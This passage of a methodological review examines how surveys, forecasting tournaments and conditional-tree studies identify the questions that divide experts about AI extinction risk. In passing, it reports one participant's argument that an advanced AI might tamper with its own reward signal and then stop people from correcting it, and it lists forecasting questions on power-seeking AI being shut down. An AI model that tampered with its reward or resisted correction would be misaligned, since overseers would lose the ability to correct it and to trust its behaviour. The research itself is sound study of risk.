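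Safety researchers may account for much of that contrast. Between 20 and 25 respondents knew scalable oversight this well. Seven safety researchers rated the statements, and none of them agreed about the off switch. If all seven were in this group, a little over 20% of the other 13 to 18 agreed. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Or belonging to a community could produce both the worry and the knowledge. Someone who joins a safety fellowship learns its vocabulary and spends time with people who share its concerns, and could adopt those concerns without being persuaded by any one concept.

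Field also randomly assigned survey respondents to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but too little for Field to claim that the readings had an effect. If people were sceptical mainly because they hadn't met the arguments, one might expect a larger change. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, though, because the excerpts took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each text.

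Briefing a panel before the first round could bring academics and safety researchers closer to the same cruxes if unfamiliarity causes their disagreement. If they disagree because they belong to different communities, the briefing would mostly teach the academics terminology.

### Where the nine statements came from

Field gave respondents statements drawn from earlier interviews instead of asking them to name their own points of disagreement. In 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting them with standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used Claude, a large language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the nine most common as statements.

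An earlier panel of AI researchers therefore shaped the list by responding to a case that the safety community had written. This method is good for finding objections to that case but poor for finding questions that neither side had raised. Several people who answered Field's optional open questions raised other concerns. One thought it a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another worried more about unethical corporations. None of the nine statements covers these concerns, so the group averages can't show whether academics and safety researchers disagree about them.

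A language model grouped the objections, and a person reading the same transcripts might have grouped them differently. O'Donovan and colleagues tried topic-modelling software on their own respondents' free-text answers, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand.

Gates's interviews also suggest that presentation affects which questions a panel takes seriously. The interviewees preferred technical material by machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. They might therefore be more receptive to a question about whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour after release than to the same concern phrased as a question about deceptive agents.

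### The large surveys of conference authors

Larger surveys avoid Field's tiny groups, but most cover only one profession. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first appeared in 2014) was an early exception. It surveyed attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were from the most-cited list. Across all respondents, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the AGI researchers gave the earliest dates. Self-selection may be part of the reason, because people who work on AGI might be expected to think it will come early, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out.

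Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors who publish at leading machine learning venues. The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), contacted 1,634 authors, of whom 352 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The newest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 but uses data from December 2024.

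For that survey, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Respondents asked when all occupations could be automated gave 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts had found a similar gap in 2016. The wording of a question can evidently affect forecasts more than moderate differences between panels do.

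Two samples from the same profession can also differ considerably. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that participants in the 2016 survey had moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076 when they were recontacted three years later, while authors contacted for the first time gave 2060. A planner might have mistaken a 16-year gap between two professions for a real disagreement.

The median respondent in the latest survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. So averaging raw VOI would give far more weight to the worried members, even on a panel drawn entirely from conference authors.

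### What conference authors are asked

Conference authors mostly answer questions that other people have written. In 2016, respondents judged Stuart Russell's argument about the danger of highly capable AI with the wrong goals, rather than proposing arguments of their own. Nearly all the questions in the 2023 survey were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Repeating the questions lets researchers measure changes in opinion, but it also preserves the choices made in the first survey about what to ask. Respondents gave dates by which AI would manage 39 tasks and said how much 11 ready-made scenarios worried them, as TIME's *Katja Grace* describes.

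None of these questions measures a crux, because the surveys collect forecasts of the tasks and of catastrophe but don't connect the two. The surveys could include a conditional question, such as how early success at one of the 39 tasks would change a respondent's forecast of extinction. With thousands of respondents, even one such question per person would give a better picture of the profession's cruxes than any small panel can.

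O'Donovan and colleagues' survey included a more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI-related preprints, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered this question, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs, while 4% named alignment and control and 3% existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as AI Impacts does, hides the diversity of their concerns.

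The two surveys are easier to reconcile than this criticism suggests. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about jobs. The order of concerns was also similar when AI Impacts gave respondents ready-made scenarios. Portfolio reports that in the latest survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The results from the open answers also depend on how they were sorted. If O'Donovan and colleagues had combined existential risk with alignment and control, the new category would have reached as much as 7%, about the same as jobs.

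A worry isn't necessarily a crux, because someone who is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation will learn little when it does, however much they dislike it. The open question is most useful to scenario builders as a source of candidate cruxes for a panel to rate.

### The people who don't answer

A response rate of 10% allows for considerable bias. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that researchers who worry about the risk were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. The share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would then fall from 40% of respondents to about 20% of the profession. On the same assumption, the share giving at least 10% in the latest survey would fall from 51% to about 26%, and the share in Field's survey who wanted technical researchers to be concerned would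 fall from 77% to about 53%. Nobody knows the true ratio, though the organisers of the 2023 survey found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. They could not compare respondents' opinions with those of people who never answered.

If worried and unworried researchers had the same cruxes, this bias would distort the forecast levels but not the scenario dimensions. The 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants gives some reason to doubt that the cruxes are the same.

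Conference surveys also miss people who no longer publish. They exclude economists and superforecasters by design, but the latest AI Impacts survey probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. Field's 14 industry respondents can't make up for this, since Field's survey recruited mostly through NeurIPS. Company staff may have seen test results that outsiders haven't, and could propose questions that conference authors would have no reason to think of.

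## The 2022 existential risk tournament: superforecasters and domain experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts worked on the same questions and competed to persuade each other. Surveys of conference authors, by contrast, leave out superforecasters, and their respondents answer alone. Rosenberg and colleagues later recruited the skeptics for their 2023 study from the tournament's participants.

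### Recruitment, teams and prizes

To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter, and anyone interested could leave an email address on an online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. They chose 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks in general.

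The other 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The organisers' original report and Williams, who wrote up the biological risk results, both give 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but her table includes answers from 88 superforecasters.

Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for good rationales. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast. This avoids having to wait for the outcome, since nobody could receive a prize after human extinction.

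Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and domain experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion.

### The forecasts

The organisers defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts of AI causing each by 2100.

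| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' figure comes from only 29 people, because "domain experts" on these questions includes only the AI experts.

Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Some people may be more inclined than others to expect disaster, and no discovery about AI would change that inclination.

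The estimates may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. When a reader pointed this out under the announcement, an Institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Even a small fraction of that effect could exceed the difference between the superforecasters and the experts.

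Despite the gap, the groups had similar priorities. When Hadshar's team asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why the gap didn't identify a crux

The main tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, so the organisers couldn't calculate anyone's VOI from it.

The tournament also had a fixed list of questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, counted 59. He would have preferred to focus on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers asked him to work on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged him to look at more. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that none of the questions was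 about whether or when superintelligence would arrive. A participant could therefore have had a clear crux but no question under which to record it.

The wording of the ultimate question also influenced the arguments. Because extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, several teams discussed whether an AI would bother to hunt down remote populations. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Remote populations are important when forecasting extinction in this sense, but would matter much less to a panel asked about a permanent loss of human control.

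Rosenberg and colleagues observe that the two groups often agreed about short-run AI developments but disagreed about extinction. This suggests that different expectations for the next few years did not cause most of the dispute. Short-run developments could still have been cruxes, because people who agree on how likely an event is can react to it differently, as Nora and Omar did.

A survey after the tournament came closer to measuring a crux. The organisers asked how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. AGI's arrival therefore seems to matter to both groups, but the experts' figure would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. On this evidence, the groups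 disagree mainly about what would happen after AGI.

The result depends on the definition, though. The organisers also asked about a world in which economic output in some year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters again gave 1%, but the experts gave 3%, so the gap shrank to a factor of three. The survey also defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, which makes all these comparisons rough.

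### Were the experts expert enough?

McCluskey wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction, possibly including some AI experts who worked on something like robot arms. Another participant, who was sceptical of the risk, complained instead that most of the people worried about AI seemed to have only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

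McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, so he could easily have missed some specialists. The organisers' report mentions well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial labs, alongside graduate students and think-tank generalists. If that description is right, the tournament had some specialists, but it isn't clear whether there were three or twenty.

AI experts were also spread thinly across the teams. They made up about a fifth of all participants, and one team's rationale refers to "the team's AI expert", which suggests it had only one. That person argued that an advanced AI might tamper with the source of its own reward and then have to stop people from correcting it. A team without an AI expert might never have discussed this possibility.

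Alexander's suspicion fits the superforecasters better than the experts. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a common concern. The expert percentages cover all 80 experts, not just the 32 in AI, but they make it unlikely that the group as a whole was new to the subject.

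Another problem with the comparison is that the experts differed from the superforecasters in their social circle as well as their knowledge, much as Field's safety researchers differed from academics. The organisers acknowledged that they could not claim the people who signed up were representative of experts in their fields. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been even less typical.

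Several months of discussion didn't bring the participants to agreement, but the tournament didn't test whether a panel of leading machine learning researchers would have given different forecasts or wanted to discuss different questions. The 2023 study of skeptics and concerned participants addressed part of the complaint by giving a more selective group more time on AI alone, and its members still converged very little.

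### Accuracy on the questions resolved so far

In September 2025, the organisers published accuracy results for the 38 questions that had resolved, out of 172 (which probably counts each date in a question separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Pooling forecasts affected accuracy far more than the choice of group did, since taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation.

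Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
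| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the experts' median was five years too late and the superforecasters' was ten years too late.

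These results seem to conflict with the original report, which found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts on the three benchmarks, at least for 2030. Both findings can be right, because two groups with similar median forecasts can still differ considerably in the probability they give to an unusually high score, and the actual scores were unusually high.

How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the four together were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended on rapid progress in similar AI systems. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is about three.

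The experts' advantage on AI questions might come from a general tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make them more accurate in AI. On two questions about climate technology, domain experts also expected more progress than superforecasters, but were less accurate. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual price of $7.50.

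### Should the better forecasters choose the cruxes?

A planner who wanted to give more weight to the group with the better record would weight the two groups almost equally based on all 38 questions, but would favour the experts based on the four AI questions. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other participants' forecasts, would favour the superforecasters. That advantage came entirely from predicting fellow superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. Participants with high reciprocal scores also tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the five in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The planner's choice of skill measure can therefore determine which view of the risk gets more weight.

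The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned before the tournament that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

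Yet short-run accuracy does affect one part of VOI, the probability of the crux itself, which is the kind of forecast the Olympiad result tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a superforecaster and an AI expert in 2022 would each have tripled their forecast of extinction on learning that AI would win gold by July 2025. If each started from their group's median forecast of extinction and its probability of an early gold, the question's VOI would have been about 0.5% of the maximum for the superforecaster and 3% for the expert. If the superforecaster had used the experts' 8.6% for an early gold, with everything else unchanged, it would have been about 2%. Underestimating AI progress can therefore lower a good crux's ranking, even when the forecaster would react to the event as an expert would.

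The result doesn't test whether tripling the forecast would have been sensible, because someone can correctly predict the date of a gold medal and still be quite wrong about what it implies for human survival. By 2030, the organisers will also know whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, an outcome to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the experts are better at predicting AI progress, but it would not help much in judging their views on what AGI would do.

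The evidence therefore supports using track records more narrowly than to weight whole groups. Organisers could take the probability of each possible crux from the people who have best forecast similar events, and keep each group's own judgments of how the crux's outcome would change its forecast of catastrophe. They would still have to check that the combined probabilities were coherent, because a likely event cannot raise a very low forecast of catastrophe by much.

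## Conditional trees: one group proposes the questions and another rates them

The tournament gave its participants a fixed list of questions. In a parallel project at the same institute, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues developed the questions through interviews instead. They asked 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters what would change their forecasts of AI-caused extinction, and drew 75 questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then made the conditional forecasts needed to calculate VOI. To be identified as a crux, a question therefore had to occur to someone in the first group and then seem informative to the second.

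### Building a tree

A conditional tree links a forecast about the distant future to events that could happen sooner. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the interviewee's probability of extinction from AI by 2100, defined as in the tournament. The interviewer then asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise this probability the most. Interviewees could join several events with "and" or "or", but they had to judge the result at least 10% likely. They chose their best candidate and said what their forecast of extinction would be if it happened.

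They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, so a typical tree followed a path of growing danger. Interviewees who expected powerful AI soon could choose earlier dates, and some who already thought extinction very likely named events that would lower their forecast. For one interviewee, whom the report calls CX, the first event was that by 2030 AI systems would shut many people out of an important part of life, for example by blacklisting them, and society would respond badly. CX's event for 2050 was that AI systems with control over the physical world would kill people, again with an inadequate response. The event for 2070 was that no aligned AGI would exist.

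Staff turned these ideas into questions with definite answers. CX's first event became a list of five conditions, any of which would count as a yes. For example, the answer would be yes if AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year, or kept at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

An interviewee's tree shows one person's path. To combine questions from several people, the organisers took four that the superforecasters had rated highly and asked for forecasts of all sixteen combinations of yes and no. Seven superforecasters replied. A simplified version of their tree uses two of the questions:

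- By 2030, will a panel of experts conclude that extinction-level pathogens are possible and could be made fairly cheaply within 70 years?
- By 2050, will AI systems have killed more than a million people without anyone intending it, and will the world have done little to prevent a repeat?

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both answers would be yes. On that branch, their forecast of extinction rises from 0.94% to 6.21%, so the branch accounts for nearly a fifth of the extinction risk they saw (2.82% × 6.21% ≈ 0.18%). If either answer is no, the forecast falls to about 0.79%.

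A planner can also use the sixteen combinations to see how likely two cruxes are to come out the same way. But the probabilities can depend heavily on one forecaster. The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023, and most of the later rise to 0.94% came from one person who went from 1% to 4.2%.

### Who proposed the questions

The organisers found their experts through recommendations from funders and their own contacts. They wanted a mix of high and low forecasts of extinction, and of long and short timelines for AI progress. But 13 of the 21 experts they recruited put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The three superforecasters joined the interviews to make up for this imbalance.

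Of the 21 experts, 15 named events directly related to alignment and 10 named concrete harms from AI. All three superforecasters named concrete harms, but three people are too few to establish a difference between the groups. The published list doesn't show which questions the superforecasters proposed, so readers can't compare ratings by type of proposer.

The list does let us compare individuals, because it labels each question with its interviewee's two-letter code. The interviewee coded CX proposed the 2030 question that superforecasters and concerned experts both later ranked first, as well as each group's top question for later dates. If the recommendations had missed CX, both groups would have had different leading cruxes. That effect is larger than most of the differences between professions in this literature, and quotas by profession would not have prevented it.

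The interview format also affected whose ideas became questions. Some interviewees, mostly older professors according to McCaslin and colleagues, wouldn't follow it, and staff sometimes couldn't turn their material into questions. All the ideas from two of the 24 interviewees remain unfinished in the published list, in both cases partly because one idea was too similar to another on the list.

### What the superforecasters found informative

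The superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The organisers used these quick judgments, among other criteria, to choose questions for a longer survey with about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters gave full ratings to 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

The interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times more informative than the platform questions (p = .025), with means of about 1.2% and 0.12% of the maximum VOI. Those resolving later were eleven times more informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. CX's question about a million deaths scored highest, at 6.3%. The question about AI shutting people out of voting, banking and other parts of life came next at 3.6%, followed by the one on whether revenue from deep learning would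 double every two years, at 1.7%. The best platform question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

Both of the top scores depended heavily on one person. For the 2030 question about exclusion, a superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of this person's forecast of extinction, and the question scored 25% of their maximum. Scores from the other seven people averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the question would lose first place, but the main result would hold because the 2030 interview questions would still score about six times the platform average, down from about ten. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers had given the question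 only 1.8% of the maximum.

Other ratings were unstable too. In the quick round, every superforecaster's answers implied a VOI of zero for the question about deep learning revenue, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between individuals' quick and considered ratings was only 0.03. No difference between the interview questions' average scores was statistically significant.

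### Was the comparison fair?

People on forecasting platforms don't usually choose questions for what the answers would reveal about extinction. Popular questions included whether a language model would beat a top chess player and whether robots would win at football. The fact that the experts' questions did better than these shows that asking for informative questions helps, but not that experts are better than other people at thinking of them. A fairer test would give platform users the same instructions as the experts and the same $1,000 prize for the best questions.

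The selection also favoured the interview questions. Most of the 13 had done well in the earlier round, while the platform questions were chosen for popularity. The organisers included two interview questions drawn at random from those ranked in the bottom half, and these averaged 0.14%, about the same as the platform questions. Discarding weak questions may therefore explain as much of the advantage as interviewing experts does, although two questions are too few to be sure.

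The interviews did produce a different mix of subjects from the questions on forecasting platforms. Alignment accounted for 20% of the topic labels that staff gave the interview questions, compared with 12% for a larger set of platform questions. Harms from AI accounted for 20%, compared with 7%. One staff member judged that existing platform questions fully or mostly covered only two of 31 ideas about alignment. This is a single person's judgment, but it suggests that a planner who relied on popular forecasting questions would miss many of the experts' concerns.

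### Questions that only one group finds informative

If superforecasters alone decide which questions to keep, they will discard any expert crux they don't share. The organisers partly guarded against this by reserving places for questions that experts were likely to favour. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts well stood in for them during the first selection, but their rankings of the 2030 questions ran opposite to the ratings that actual experts later gave. The experts gave their second-highest rating to one of the two questions drawn from the bottom half, about AI buying goods and services autonomously. Some of the discarded questions might have done equally well.

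A second panel of 11 people concerned about AI risk gave the later expert ratings, with four to six of them rating each question. The panel's average forecast of extinction was 16.8%. Both groups rated 13 questions, including two from the platforms. The table shows seven of these questions, with each score as a percentage of the maximum and its rank among the 13.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
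|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% (7th) | 14.71% (1st) |
| High spending on AI, with alignment difficult and politicians inattentive | 0.54% (6th) | 10.19% (2nd) |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% (12th) | 4.19% (3rd) |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% (3rd) | 3.00% (4th) |
| AI shuts many people out of important parts of life by 2030 | 3.55% (1st) | 1.26% (5th) |
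| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% (2nd) | 0.64% (9th) |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible by 2030 | 1.37% (4th) | 0.18% (12th) |

The groups' top three questions don't overlap, so a planner who needed three axes would get different ones from each group. The rank correlation across all 13 questions is about 0.04. The experts ranked a platform question third, so the finding that platform questions are uninformative may not hold for them.

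Some of this disagreement could be noise. The superforecasters' average rankings of the seven interview questions for 2030 correlated at only 0.11 between the two rounds, so two surveys of the same people differed about as much as the two groups did. Their rankings of the six interview questions for later dates correlated at 0.83, which makes the disagreement about aligned AGI harder to dismiss as noise. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average be more worried, but the superforecasters would be slightly less worried, possibly because they would assume that no AGI existed at all.

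The groups also differed over when the most useful evidence would arrive. The experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 far more informative than those about 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63% of the maximum (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%. Scenarios for 2030 would therefore leave out most of what the experts thought would change their minds.

In the 2023 study, too, the concerned group's most informative question was about 2070 and not 2030, but the two studies are not independent. The same eight superforecasters took part in both, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the concerned groups overlapped substantially.

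### What other panels could test

Every rater in the first panel was a sceptical superforecaster and every rater in the second was a concerned expert, so the comparison, like the 2023 study, cannot separate the effect of profession from that of opinion. A better test would use safety researchers who think extinction very unlikely and superforecasters who think it a serious risk. If those safety researchers still ranked aligned AGI first, profession would be the more likely explanation for the panels' different rankings. If they ranked the questions as the sceptical superforecasters did, the more likely explanation would be the panels' different forecasts of extinction.

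The study had no panel of economists. Economists could test whether the deep learning revenue question helps much in predicting extinction or mainly reflects the raters' ideas about how industries grow. They would be even more useful proposing questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how a person can take someone else's breakdown of a problem and fill in their own probabilities. Raters do roughly the same here, so they can miss a crux that belongs to a different breakdown. The best design would have each group propose questions and every group rate all of them.

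Larger panels would also help. McCaslin and colleagues have opened four of the most informative questions to forecasters on Metaculus, with matching conditional questions about extinction. This can reduce the noise from having only eight raters, but it will do little to broaden the panel, because a public forecasting site will mostly add people who enjoy forecasting.

### Changes made for the raters

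Question writers sometimes adjusted thresholds or removed conditions to make questions easier to rate and to keep the events from being too likely or too unlikely. These changes could alter the crux. For example, CX's original event for 2030 included an inadequate response by society, but the finished question left that out.

A reader of the summary asked why such an event would make the experts so much more worried, since a visible warning might persuade governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It added that the concerned group in the 2023 study would have become less worried after a series of deadly or costly warnings. Because the condition was missing, raters had to guess how society would respond, so two people with the same beliefs about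 AI could move their forecasts in opposite directions if they disagreed about what governments would do.

### Replacing the proposers or the raters with machines

The full process took more than 20 interviews and a lot of staff time, and McCaslin and colleagues suggested that language models could reduce this work. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can propose good cruxes. Eight models each suggested one crux for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers measured how far the market price moved when each crux was answered, instead of asking people for conditional forecasts. Three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, narrowly beat a baseline that used randomly chosen times, and the weaker models did not clearly beat it. Newer models may do better, but the method needs an active market and an ultimate question that resolves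 fairly soon, so it can't replace raters on the question of extinction by 2100.

Models are also poor at anticipating their own disagreements. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the points on which their repeated forecasts of the same event would differ. The answers matched the actual differences less often than randomly shuffled answers would have. People may be better at this, but the interviews also relied on people predicting what would change their own minds. Organisers could partly check these predictions by having interviewees rate their own finished questions alongside other people's, without telling them whose were whose. If interviewees didn't find their own questions more informative, either the rewriting had changed the crux or they had misjudged what would change their minds.

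## Economists, technologists and policy researchers in the surveys of 2025 and 2026

Two later surveys from the Forecasting Research Institute come closer to separating profession from opinion, because the institute recruited people for their occupation, regardless of their views on AI risk. In both, differences between typical members of two professions were small compared with differences among members of the same profession. These surveys are the strongest evidence that a planner needn't worry much about the mix of professions on a panel, though most of their questions concern forecasts rather than cruxes.

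### Recruiting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey, begun in June 2025, in which the same people answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month. 339 experts took part in at least one of the first three rounds: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

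The organisers built a separate sampling frame for each profession. For computer science, they listed highly cited authors and people who had written top-rated conference papers. For economics, they listed cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent American economists, and people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI. Industry invitees had contributed to leading models or worked at well-funded AI companies, and policy invitees did research at think tanks and similar organisations. Invitees could recommend others. The organisers then classified everyone by current job, so a computer scientist who had moved to an AI company counted as industry staff.

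About 11% of the people in the policy frame and 3% of those in the industry frame took part. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of people who had responded less often, and the overall forecasts hardly changed. But weighting can't supply any inside knowledge that the lab employees who declined may have had.

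### Differences between the professions

Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of four professions on 68 forecasts about AI progress, taken from 14 questions, many of which asked about several dates or for several percentiles. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. About 20 would be expected by chance alone, and the comparisons overlap heavily because the same people answered related questions, so the surplus of 12 is weak evidence of real differences. They conclude that the professions do not differ systematically, and note that this conflicts with the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and company staff are optimistic.

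Comparisons between small groups can miss real differences, however. The researchers measure a gap between two groups with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random member of the first group gives a higher forecast than a random member of the second, minus the chance of a lower one. Experts expected faster progress than the public, with an average gap of 0.16. With 68 economists and 76 computer scientists, a gap must reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so a single comparison of the two professions would miss a gap of 0.16 more than half the time.

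Over 408 comparisons, though, gaps of that size would have been significant roughly 40% of the time. If all the professions differed by the same amount, a rate of 7.8% would suggest a delta of only about 0.05, meaning a member of one profession would give the higher forecast 52 or 53 times in a hundred. The result is therefore good evidence against widespread large differences, but weaker evidence against a large difference on two or three particular questions. Such a difference could matter if a planner needs only two or three axes.

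Superforecasters were further from the experts, differing significantly on about three forecasts in ten, and in most of those cases they expected less progress. The median expert thought driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the median member of the public and 8% for the median superforecaster. But superforecasters were the most optimistic about medicine. They expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for experts and 15% for the public.

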